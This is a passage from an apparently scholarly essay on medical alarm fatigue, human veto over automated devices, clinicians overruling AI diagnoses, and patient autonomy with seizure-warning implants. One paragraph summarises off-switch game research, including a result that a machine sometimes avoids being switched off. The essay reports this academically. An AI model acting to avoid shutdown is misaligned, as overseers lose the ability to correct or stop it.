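| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 32.0 min |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

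In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long after 80 needless alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. After 80 or more needless alarms, one alarm in ten went unanswered for more than an hour, a delay that a hospital tracking only the median would have missed.

Alarm fatigue would explain these delays, but so would a heavy workload. A very sick child may set off more alarms and also leave the nurse with more to do elsewhere, and the study was too small to adjust for differences like these. Nurses outside the room also had little information about each alarm, because the message on their phones gave only a room number and the word "monitor".

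A larger study from the same hospital makes the nurses look better. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* describes 551 hours of video of 38 nurses and 100 patients. Nurses took about seven minutes on average to respond to an alarm, but less than one minute when the alarm was actionable. They responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms. Christopher Bonafide, who led both studies, and his team think the nurses were good at predicting which alarms would matter. If so, slow responses to the rest were partly a sensible use of time. However, HealthDay reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were critical, and an average over 50 alarms can hide a few dangerous delays. Bonafide and colleagues warn that a late response to an impending cardiac arrest "could be catastrophic", as quoted in Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms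 varies based on intuition* (2017).

The Philadelphia team also found that responses slowed a little with each hour of a shift, and that nurses came faster when they had only one patient or when no family member was in the room. Nurses could show all of these patterns without having lost trust in the monitor. In a study of adult surgical patients that Paine and colleagues review, nurses took 58 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds to those with the fewest, but the number of false alarms made no detectable difference. The total number of alarms may therefore slow people down even when the alarms are true.

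*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms over two months in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones in 132 seconds. Response times rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour when the alarm was severe, but for every five or so extra alarms an hour when it was less severe. Staff seem to have kept responding quickly to the most urgent alarms by neglecting the others. These times can't rule out fatigue, though, because staff can confirm an alarm by pressing a button without examining the patient.

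Nurses may respond even more slowly when patients have private rooms. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, filmed ten newborns in private intensive care rooms for about 2,400 hours. When no nurse was already in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds for 26% of critical alarms. In a questionnaire, most nurses at the same unit called these alarms clinically relevant but did not think every one required action.

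### Reported fatigue and proven harm

The neonatal nurses' reports differed from what they did, which is a reason for caution because most research on alarm fatigue relies on questionnaires. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found questionnaires far more common than direct measurements of behaviour. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. This is good evidence that nurses find alarms a burden and know that they or their colleagues sometimes silence or ignore them, but it doesn't show how many real emergencies went unanswered.

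Patients have died after staff missed alarms. Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before a cardiac arrest. Nobody on duty remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded in 2010 that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Bråberg and colleagues report two deaths from breathing problems after someone had switched off the alarms or the monitor. Staff had no working alarm to ignore in those two cases, so they show the danger of disabling a device more clearly than the danger of growing used to its alarms.

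Such cases show that a missed alarm can kill, but not how often this happens or how many deaths a monitor that sounded fewer alarms would prevent. In the larger Philadelphia study, according to HealthDay, slow responses endangered none of the 100 patients. When ignoring alarms rarely leads to harm, staff can become less vigilant. In *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed a nurse manager in Beijing who said she sometimes paid less attention to alarms because bad outcomes seemed so rare.

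### What an override rate can and cannot show

Doctors face a similar problem when they prescribe. Hospital software checks each order against the patient's allergies, other drugs and kidney function, and warns the doctor about possible dangers. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (Ye and Bronstein, 2025) lists alert fatigue among the main difficulties with such systems. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts.

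A 90% override rate can come from a careful doctor or a dangerous one. Suppose the software gives each of two doctors 100 alerts, of which ten matter. One reads them all, overrides the 90 irrelevant ones and heeds the other ten. The other overrides 90 without reading them, including about nine of the ten that matter. To tell the two doctors apart, someone has to examine their individual decisions.

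*Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) reports that prescribers overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts, and that reviewers judged about 53% of the overrides they examined appropriate. That share varied widely by type of alert, from 92% for allergy warnings to only 12% for warnings about kidney function. No single rule about whether the prescriber or the software should prevail would suit both types.

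In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, Wong and colleagues (2018) judged 81.6% of doctors' 2,448 overrides of medication alerts to be appropriate. Actual or potential drug harm followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones.

### The operators who pressed "proceed"

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). When the machine detected certain faults, it paused and showed a short message, often just the word "malfunction" and a number. The operator could resume treatment up to five times by pressing P, for "proceed", before the machine required a full restart.

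Pauses were routine, and a therapist at one clinic reported about 40 malfunctions on some days. Staff attributed them to doses that were too low. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become used to the messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. During her training she had also come to believe that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

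In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine corrected a typing mistake quickly enough to trigger a hidden software fault. The machine paused with "Malfunction 54", and its display indicated that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units of radiation prescribed. He had in fact already received a massive overdose. When the operator pressed P to continue, the machine fired again. He died five months later.

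Even someone with perfect concentration might have pressed P. This operator couldn't tell from the message what was wrong, the dose display was false, and after months of harmless pauses she had learned to treat pressing P as the normal response. The manufacturer's later plan of corrections replaced the cryptic messages with meaningful ones and required operators to re-enter the treatment settings after any interruption involving the dose. Operators still controlled the machine, but they could no longer resume a possibly dangerous treatment with one keystroke.

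### Alarms at home

At home, there is usually no nurse to notice an alarm that the carer misses, and the carer may be asleep. NightWatch, a Dutch armband, measures a child's movement and heart rate at night and alerts a carer to possible major seizures. In *Temporal Divergence of True and False Alarms in Pediatric Nocturnal Seizure Monitoring*, Shahbakhti, Bosch and colleagues (2026) compared 2,876 NightWatch alarms with video recordings of 65 children, who wore the armband for a median of 47 nights. They found that 742 of the alarms (25.8%) were true.

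All the children were having at least one major seizure a week when they entered the trials, which raised the share of alarms that were true. If they had had a tenth as many seizures and the same number of false alarms, only about 3% of alarms would have been true. But the researchers counted alarms for minor seizures as false, and without brain recordings they couldn't tell how many such alarms there were.

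The armband's false alarms were most common around waking. The hours between six and nine in the morning made up about 21% of the monitoring period but had 30% of the false alarms. Based on the researchers' hourly ratios, an alarm had about a 40% chance of being true between nine and ten in the evening, compared with about 12% between eight and nine in the morning. A parent who learns from the mornings that alarms are usually false may expect the same in the evening, when alarms are much more likely to be true.

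Shahbakhti and colleagues know of no study that has specifically examined what causes alarm fatigue in people who use seizure detectors. *What Makes a Good Home-Based Nocturnal Seizure Detector?* points out that a false alarm can burden both the patient and the carer by waking them. One user of an implanted warning device complained that it was "always red", a problem with the device that more discipline from the patient would not fix.

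Glucose sensors, which warn people with diabetes that their blood sugar is too low or too high, have a different mix of errors. Low blood sugar is far more common than a seizure in people who use insulin, so a larger share of alarms can be true. But lying on the sensor can produce a false low reading, and a correct alarm may continue after the person has already eaten something sweet. *Response to Nocturnal Alarms Using a Real-Time Glucose Sensor* (Buckingham et al., 2005) reports that children and teenagers with diabetes who slept with an early sensor woke to 29% of individual alarms, but to 66% of episodes when repeated alarms were grouped together. Some of them may have been sleeping too deeply to hear the alarm, and they would need a louder one or a receiver for a parent, since reducing false alarms would not wake them. Some manufacturers instead include alerts that users cannot dismiss,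 which get attention but give users less control.

### Repairing the alarm

The simplest remedy is to make the alarm less sensitive. In a randomised trial described by Paine and colleagues, lowering the oxygen alarm limit from 90% to 85% for patients recovering from anaesthesia cut alarms by 61%, but the patients had significantly more episodes of genuinely low oxygen. Researchers later calculated from the trial's data that waiting 15 seconds before sounding the alarm would have reduced alarms by a similar amount, because brief dips often correct themselves. The delay would also have postponed the warning when oxygen fell suddenly and severely.

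Personal alarm limits make more sense than a single limit for everyone, since a heart rate of 135 may be an emergency in one patient and normal for another. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) describes a children's unit where adjusting heart and breathing limits by about 15% cut needless alarms by up to 43%. In another unit, however, personal limits were followed by more alarms overall. For NightWatch, Shahbakhti and colleagues suggest thresholds that vary with the time of night or with whether the child is awake. They warn that real seizures also happen in the early morning, so a less sensitive morning setting could miss some.

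Fixing faults in measurement is the best place to start, because it removes false alarms without raising the threshold for a real emergency. The San Francisco patient who produced 45% of the examined rhythm alarms had weak signals from the limb electrodes but a good signal from the chest electrode. Drew and colleagues argue that software using all the available signals could have recognised the heartbeat correctly. False alarms also occurred because the monitor's pacemaker setting was switched on for only a third of patients with pacemakers.

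Ranking alarms by urgency also looks promising, given how quickly the Swedish staff confirmed the severe ones. Paine and colleagues found two studies in which hospitals had fewer alarms after reclassifying them. Only one of the studies checked for harm, and it found no increase. But a ranking helps only if staff can recognise and trust it. The nurses in Beijing complained to Liu and colleagues about inaccurate alarm levels and sounds they couldn't tell apart.

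Training has produced smaller improvements. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before receiving a manual and 46.9% afterward. They still silenced, ignored or were late to answer more than half of the alarms.

None of this research shows that reducing alarms saves lives. Ferreira and colleagues found that studies rarely measured what happened to patients, and that most took place in a single hospital without a randomised comparison. Klopfenstein and colleagues add that nobody yet knows whether cutting needless alarms reduces alarm fatigue. A hospital that removes half its alarms should measure, before and after the change, how quickly staff reach patients with real emergencies, because the number of alarms alone doesn't show whether patients are safer.

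### Whether a tired person should lose the veto

If people stop responding to warnings, a designer might conclude that the device should act without waiting for a person. A computer doesn't get tired, and a person may respond too late to an emergency that kills within minutes. On the Philadelphia ward, when a patient's monitor had given 80 or more needless alarms in two hours, the slowest tenth of responses took more than an hour.

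But removing the person doesn't reduce the number of false alarms, and each one would then trigger an unnecessary treatment. A device that treated every ventricular tachycardia alarm in San Francisco would have treated 3,352 false ones, some of them in patients who were moving about normally. The nurses who didn't run to every alarm were also protecting patients from the monitor's errors. Fatigue makes a human check less valuable, but a device that is too inaccurate to keep a nurse's attention will rarely be accurate enough to replace her. The exception is a treatment that does almost no harm when it is unnecessary, such as a pulse of brain stimulation that the patient can't feel.

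Manufacturers have an incentive to set alarm thresholds low to avoid blame for missed emergencies, but low thresholds create the false alarms that exhaust users. If that exhaustion justified transferring control to the device, the case for letting a device act alone would be strongest for the products with the most false alarms.

Repairing the alarm first is the better policy, but it has limits. When events are very rare and the sensor is imperfect, even the best threshold may leave most alarms false, and patients can't wait indefinitely for a better sensor. If people still miss real emergencies after the fixable faults are repaired, there are smaller steps than removing the veto. A hospital can send an unanswered alarm to a second nurse. A manufacturer can make the most dangerous kind of override harder and leave the others alone, as the Therac-25's manufacturer did. A device can also act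 by itself for one well-tested emergency and only advise about everything else.

It also matters who holds the veto. Hospitals let nurses and doctors dismiss alarms because they trust their judgment, so evidence that clinicians judge alarms badly is a reason to limit that power. A patient's power to stop a device that acts on her own body doesn't depend on how alert she is. If red lights have worn out the woman on the ladder, her doctors have good reason to offer her a quieter device, or a silent one like Maya's, but she still has the right to refuse it.

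## Comparing the device's errors with the person's

After a patient accepts a device, someone still has to decide whether it will treat her on its own and whether she gets a chance to stop it. Richter would decide by how much time she has. The answer also depends on how often she and the device are wrong and how much harm their mistakes do. A short calculation can combine these error rates and harms.

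### When the device should act

Let p be the chance that an intervention is needed at the moment the device would make it. Let F be the harm of a needless intervention and M the harm of missing a needed one. If the device acts, the expected harm is (1 − p)F, because the intervention is needless with probability 1 − p. If it holds back, the expected harm is pM. Acting is better when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which rearranges to:

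p > F/(F + M)

If missing a needed pulse of brain stimulation is 20 times as bad as giving a needless one (F = 1 and M = 20), the device should act whenever p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. In one of the NeuroVista patients' better fortnights, a third of red lights came before a seizure. A stimulator with that record should act, even though two-thirds of its pulses would be needless.

These harm values are illustrative, and changing them changes the answer. M should include only harm that the treatment would have prevented. If pulses stop half of the seizures they target, M falls to 10 and the threshold rises to about 9%. The same rule applies to the woman on the ladder, whose chance of a seizure during an hour of red light was about 1%. She should climb down if a fall would be more than 99 times as bad as an unnecessary interruption, as it probably would be from a high ladder.

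### Adding a veto

Now suppose the device announces each intervention and the person can stop it. Let s be the share of needless interventions she stops, e the share of needed ones she wrongly stops, and c the cost of asking her, including any harm from the delay. The veto prevents harm of (1 − p)sF and causes harm of peM + c. Compared with a device that always acts, it helps when:

(1 − p)sF > peM + c

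If p = 1/3, F = 1, M = 20, s = 0.8 and c = 0, the left side is 2/3 × 0.8, or about 0.53, and the right side is about 6.67e, so the veto helps only while e is below 0.08. With these values, a patient who stops four in five needless pulses and one in ten needed pulses does herself more harm than good.

| Harm of a missed intervention (M) | Cost of asking (c) | Veto helps while e is below |
|---|---|---|
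| 5 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.065 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

If asking adds more than about 0.53 units of harm, the veto isn't worth having in this example, even if she never stops a needed pulse. When c is zero, the veto prevents 0.2 units of harm per intervention if e is 0.05, but adds 0.8 if e is 0.2. A patient worn out by false alarms may start pressing stop by reflex, which could be enough to raise her e from 0.05 to 0.2.

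At the break-even point, about 95% of her stops are correct, but they give her no net benefit because each wrong stop does as much harm as 20 correct ones prevent. Being right most of the time is therefore a poor test of whether someone should be able to override a device that prevents serious harm.

The value of her veto depends on how well she can tell needless pulses from needed ones. In this example, she has to be more than ten times as likely to stop a needless pulse as a needed one. Someone who presses stop at random has equal values of s and e, so her veto helps only when p is below 4.8%, where the device shouldn't be acting anyway. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person overseeing a system needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. A patient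 with a stop button and a coloured light has the power but very little of the knowledge.

A good judge can also make a device worth using when it is too inaccurate to act by itself. If p is only 2%, doing nothing results in 0.4 units of harm, and letting the device act alone results in 0.98. If the device instead proposes the action to a person with s = 0.8 and e = 0.08, the total falls to about 0.23.

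### Warning, acting and blocking

Engineers have studied the same choice in cars. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) considers a driver who fails to brake when the car ahead slows sharply. The car's computer must detect both the danger and the driver's failure to respond. It can then sound a warning or brake by itself.

The calculation multiplies the probabilities that each step succeeds. If the computer recognises 95% of dangers and 95% of failures to brake, automatic braking prevents about 90% of the accidents. If drivers act in time on 70% of warnings, a warning prevents about 63%. These percentages are only examples, but automatic braking ranks higher for any values because a warning adds a step that can fail.

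False interventions are equally common in both designs, since the computer makes the same mistakes whether it warns or brakes. But a false warning annoys the driver and weakens trust, while needless emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision. Inagaki and Sheridan don't weigh these harms against the accidents prevented, so their ranking doesn't show which design is better overall. The formulas above can show this, given values for F and M.

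Waiting for more information would reduce the computer's errors but leave the driver less time to respond. This delay is a bigger problem for a warning system than for an automatic one. A seizure device that lets the patient veto its action has the same difficulty, because by the time its prediction is most reliable, it may be too late to ask the patient.

In their second case, a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. The computer can warn the driver, block the steering completely, or make the wheel harder to turn. Blocking prevents the most accidents. In simulator experiments by Inagaki and two other colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept being blocked, even though the simulated computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do,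 but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. They conclude that a machine must sometimes take over without being asked, and that the driver should often be able to take control back.

If patients react like drivers, they will probably accept a defibrillator, which acts when they can't, more easily than a pain pump that doesn't respond when they press the button. The stiffened wheel is a useful compromise because it makes mistaken overrides harder but still lets a determined person override. In the formula, it lowers e but also lowers s somewhat.

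*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a more general argument for leaving the veto in place. It models a robot that is built to benefit a person but is unsure whether a planned action would do so. The robot can act, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for her to allow or stop it. If she always judges her own benefit correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could either help or harm her. If she makes mistakes, and the robot's estimate of the benefit follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is σ²R − |μ|C. Here R measures how closely her choices follow her real benefit, and C is the chance that she reverses the robot's best guess. Waiting is therefore better when the robot is very unsure and she is a good judge, and worse when the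 robot is nearly certain and she is a poor one, like a toddler alone in a self-driving car. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when each side has information the other lacks, the best joint policy sometimes has the machine avoid being switched off even by a perfectly rational person. This applies to seizure implants, since the patient can't see her brain activity and the implant can't detect how much she minds a pulse. The argument for a veto therefore supports leaving her the choices that depend on what she wants, but gives much weaker support for asking her whether a seizure is coming.

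### When clinicians overrule an algorithm

Critics of human review argue that if an AI is consistently more accurate than doctors, having a doctor check its answers only adds errors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* sets out this argument and notes that doctors often dismiss correct suggestions in favour of their first impressions.

A recent study of ear disease gives it some support. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 clinicians to diagnose 100 images, first alone and then three months later with an AI's suggestions. The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They later accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right 96% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33, or about 32%. Professors were right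 in 11 of their 26 rejections, senior trainees in 14 of 30, and junior trainees in 8 of 48.

The AI was right on 95 of the 100 images, so if the clinicians had always copied it, they would have made 1,235 correct diagnoses. With its help, the clinicians actually made 1,171, which was far more than they made alone but 64 fewer than if they had copied it every time. Stubbornness doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because in 33 cases a clinician who had first given the same correct answer as the AI gave a wrong one three months later, with the right answer on the screen.

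The test also favoured the AI. Yi and colleagues left out every image that two specialists disagreed on, which probably removed many of the hard cases, and clinicians saw a still picture without the patient's history. Junior trainees' low success rate is a good reason to ask them to check with someone before rejecting the AI, but it doesn't show how they would do with a patient in the room.

Insulin-dosing software has done well in real patients. Dubois, Van Herpe and colleagues (2017), in *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients*, randomly assigned 1,550 intensive care patients to insulin dosing by nurses alone or by nurses with software advice that they could overrule. Glucose was in the target range for a median of 67% of the time with the software and 47% without it, and dangerously low glucose was no more common with the software. Part of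 the benefit may have come from more frequent blood tests, which the software also prompted. The trial had no group in which the software acted alone, so it can't show whether patients would have done better without the nurses' veto.

Evidence from lung scans favours clinicians more. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) looked at later scans of patients in whom radiologists had rejected an AI's finding of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. On 65% of those scans, the radiologist and the AI agreed there was no clot, and on 31% they agreed there was one. The first figure suggests that radiologists were usually right to reject the finding. But clots can dissolve or form between scans, so a later scan is an imperfect check on an earlier decision.

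The accuracy of each system helps explain why these results differ from the finding that most overrides of drug alerts in intensive care were appropriate. If most of a system's warnings are irrelevant, even a careless doctor will usually be right to dismiss them. If the system is right 95% of the time, most rejections will be wrong unless the doctor is very good at spotting the other 5%. A hospital therefore can't assume that a finding about overrides of one system applies to another.

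The way a system presents its advice also affects how often people follow it when it is wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that physicians followed a wrong AI diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases when they saw the standard output. When the AI gave a list of possible diagnoses, they followed its wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. Designers who measure s and e with one screen layout should measure them again if they change the layout.

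Researchers have studied patients' own corrections less. *Glucose Control, Disease Burden, and Educational Gaps*, an exploratory study of a diabetes app, found that users changed 273 of 842 suggested insulin doses, raising 172 and lowering 101. Their glucose afterwards was no different from when they accepted the suggestion. The changes may have made no difference, or users may have made them in the very cases where the suggested dose would have worked badly.

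### Whom to follow when they disagree

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, divide philosophers' general answers to such disagreements into deferring to the AI, overruling it and seeking a second opinion. Bjerring and Busch hold that a doctor who aimed only to be right would follow a superior AI, but they worry that this would undermine patient-centred care. Official guidance more often calls for a human who can overrule the system. Kempt and Nagel would bring in another doctor whenever the first disagrees with the AI's diagnosis, because two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility.

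Pozzi and colleagues test these answers on an imaginary case. A 75-year-old with a history of internal bleeding has a small clot in the lung. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor, who has seen that the patient is stable and has heard about earlier bad experiences with these drugs, prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Deferring to the AI would ignore what the doctor learned at the bedside. The doctor could overrule it, but might then miss a useful warning, and the guidance rarely explains when overruling is justified. Consulting a second doctor would take time, and that doctor might suggest a third treatment.

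Pozzi and colleagues recommend finding out why the doctor and the AI disagree. The two may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or value the possible outcomes differently. In this case, both recommendations are cautious, but one guards against the clot and the other against bleeding. The doctor might settle on a short course of blood thinners. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard procedure would suit every disagreement.

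Their diagnosis is convincing and explains why accuracy alone can't settle a dispute over bleeding and clots. Their advice suits decisions that allow time for thought. A closed-loop device needs a standard procedure because it has to respond within seconds, when nobody is deliberating. The patient and doctor can discuss the choice beforehand and adjust the settings to match. A compromise is also not always safer than either proposal. Half a shock from a defibrillator might hurt the patient without restoring the heartbeat.

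Pozzi and colleagues also object to treating agreement between a doctor and an AI as proof that both are right. The two can make the same mistake, and the AI's answer then makes the doctor more confident in it. In interviews reported in *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, cardiologists said they would rely on an AI if it confirmed their own view. A doctor who works this way will question the AI only when its answer differs from their own, and will miss any mistake they both make.

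### What the rule leaves out

Shared errors are also a problem for the veto formula. The value of s must come from cases where the device is wrong, and a person's general accuracy can be a very poor guide to it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. If s in the worked case were 0.455 instead of 0.8, the veto would help only if e were below about 0.046.

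Some of this overlap would exist even if the person never saw the device's answer, because the same cases are hard for both. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors who couldn't see the suggestion still gave that diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Experience may not correct such errors quickly. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly labelled as more or less sensitive to a medicine, and they struggled to learn from the results that the labels were wrong.

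A device that withholds its uncertain predictions can still mislead people. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure. They chose correctly 62% of the time alone and 55% of the time with an inaccurate AI that withheld its less certain predictions. They did better than when they saw all its predictions, but they still missed more cases needing treatment than they did alone. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

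People do better when they have information that the device lacks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a US child welfare hotline where a software fault gave some families the wrong risk score. Some scores required an investigation unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. Workers overrode 34% of these scores overall, but 43% of those caused by the fault. They also investigated about 60% of families whose scores were middling but should have been higher, compared with about 30% of other families with similar scores. The workers had heard the calls and could look up the original records. They had also learned the job before the software arrived, so newer staff might not do as well.

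Users of insulin pumps often know things that the pump's glucose readings don't show, such as that they are about to go running or have just eaten a fatty meal. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* notes that automated systems can struggle with illness and other causes of unusually high insulin needs, partly because safety limits cap how much they deliver. In *Physical activity and hybrid closed loop technology in adults*, users asked for more ways to override the pump in unusual situations. But users who took the pump off to exercise, or ate carbohydrates without entering them, had high glucose afterwards. Users who can enter planned exercise into the pump may not need to override it.

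Patients can also differ widely from the average. Suppose that patients wrongly stop 8% of needed pulses on average, so that the veto in the worked case neither helps nor harms. Half of them might stop 2% and the other half 14%. The veto would then reduce harm by 0.4 units per intervention in the first group and increase it by the same amount in the second. A patient's judgement can also change from one minute to the next. If the start of a seizure impairs it, it will be worst when the pulse is needed, and a test on an ordinary afternoon will underestimate e.

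The values of F and M are also the patient's to set. Someone whom the pulses leave too tired to work might consider a missed pulse only three times as bad as a needless one, which would raise the threshold from 4.8% to 25%. Some patients will also value being asked, whatever they answer, which makes c negative for them. If c is −0.2, the veto in the worked case helps until e reaches 0.11. A manufacturer that sets one threshold for all patients chooses these values for them.

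Even with the right values for a particular patient, the formulas show only which arrangement would lead to less harm. They don't give the device, or the doctor who programs it, a right to decide for her. Still, many people would willingly give an accurate system control. In a survey experiment, *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, respondents were about 18 percentage points more likely to choose a medical visit if a clinician was present, and about 32 points more likely if the AI performed better than specialists. Doctors can reasonably offer such patients a device that acts alone. If a patient wants a veto, doctors can show her how much harm the veto is likely to cause or prevent before she chooses.

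## What patients report about being warned or treated automatically

A patient choosing between a device with a warning light, one whose actions she can veto, and one that acts silently needs some idea of what each is like to live with, but very few people can tell her. When philosophers began to argue about predictive implants in 2015, they had little more than one patient's account to draw on. Researchers have since interviewed more people with implants, but the numbers are still small.

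### Does a predictive implant threaten autonomy?

Frederic Gilbert, an ethicist at the University of Tasmania, raised concerns about patients' autonomy in *A Threat to Autonomy?* (2015). He quoted a patient who was pleased with NeuroVista's implant, felt more at ease going out alone and relied less on family. Gilbert accepted that the patient felt more in control, but he doubted that this was enough to show that autonomy was not at risk. John Danaher discusses the article in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

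He worried that patients would rely too much on devices that advise them. A patient who plans her day around the light may stop noticing other signs of danger, and in time she may find it hard to tell her own decisions from the device's advice. Some patients have an aura, a sensation that warns them of a seizure. *The Effects of Closed-Loop Brain Implants on Autonomy and Deliberation* (2018), which draws on interviews from the same trial, describes one aura called Kermit the frog. A patient who ignored her aura because the light wasn't red would be taking a real risk, since about a third of the average patient's seizures came without a red light.

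When a device treats a patient automatically, she can't use her own judgment to influence its response at that moment. Gilbert requires that she be able to disengage the device. Like the RNS System's magnet, this gives her a say over the treatment but not over any single pulse. However, a patient who disengages a stimulator to escape one unwelcome effect also loses its protection.

Danaher tests both kinds of device against three conditions for autonomy from the philosopher Joseph Raz. An autonomous person can reason about how to reach her goals, has enough options, and is free from coercion and manipulation. Each condition is a matter of degree. A seizure temporarily removes a person's ability to reason, so a device that prevents seizures may leave her more autonomous overall even if it makes some decisions without her. Danaher adds that she agreed to the implant and can review its settings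 with her doctors. He compares this to a Ulysses contract, in which a person binds her later self.

He finds advisory devices less troubling, but worries that an insurer could make cover conditional on following the device's advice. The woman on the ladder would still be free to ignore a red light, but she might lose her insurance. The patient's control therefore depends partly on who else can see the device's records and what they may do with them.

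David Trafimow replied to Gilbert that predictive implants are unlikely to decrease patients' autonomy. Another reply was that Gilbert had identified a threat to authenticity, a person's sense of being herself. Someone who has organised her life around epilepsy may gain control over her actions but feel less like herself once the device changes how she lives. On this view, the feeling should fade as she adjusts, and therapy after surgery could help. The distinction matters because a veto might restore lost control but wouldn't help a patient who has all the control she wants and doesn't feel like herself.

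Gilbert soon came to view predictive brain implants more favourably. In *Are Predictive Brain Implants an indispensable feature of autonomy?*, Gilbert and Cook (2015) conclude from patients' reports that the implants are indispensable to autonomy rather than a threat to it. "Indispensable" is too strong, since one of the patients Gilbert interviewed ignored the device and carried on as before. The 2018 article is more cautious, accepting that a forecast gives patients control over how to respond but also examining the risks of keeping them in the loop.

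### Six people who lived with the warning light

The fullest account of those patients is *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017). The researchers interviewed six of the 15 people who had received NeuroVista's implant, five in person for about an hour each and one by email. They asked open questions and sorted the answers into three themes: living with epilepsy, feeling in control, and sense of self.

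Four of the six patients felt more in control or more confident. Patient 1 "could push on and do what I wanted to do", which included playing cricket. Patient 2 did things they would not normally have done, and Patient 5 felt more confident "in some respects". Patient 6, the most enthusiastic, said the device had seemed like an alien at first, then a teddy bear, and finally part of her. She said "with this device I found myself" and reported that nothing could stop her, that she slept better and felt less stressed, and that she could bake and bathe safely.

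A bath could still have been dangerous, because the red light missed so many seizures. Gilbert and colleagues cite her belief that she could do anything as an example of a distorted view of one's capacities, although they regard the change in her as largely restorative. Her case is a good reason to measure what patients do with their new confidence as well as how confident they feel. A designer who measured only satisfaction would count her as a complete success, even if she was now taking risks that the device couldn't justify.

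Patient 4 ignored the signals and "just kept on doing" their own thing. They may have had alarm fatigue, or they may have thought about it and preferred to live as before.

Patient 3 had a much worse experience. She had suffered seizures since she was sixteen and had coped by pretending they didn't exist. She said the device "was always beeping and always red" and made her feel she had no control over what she was going to do. Before the implant she had felt strange only during a seizure, but now she felt strange all the time. She didn't want anyone to see the device, and she became depressed in a way she recognised from earlier episodes.

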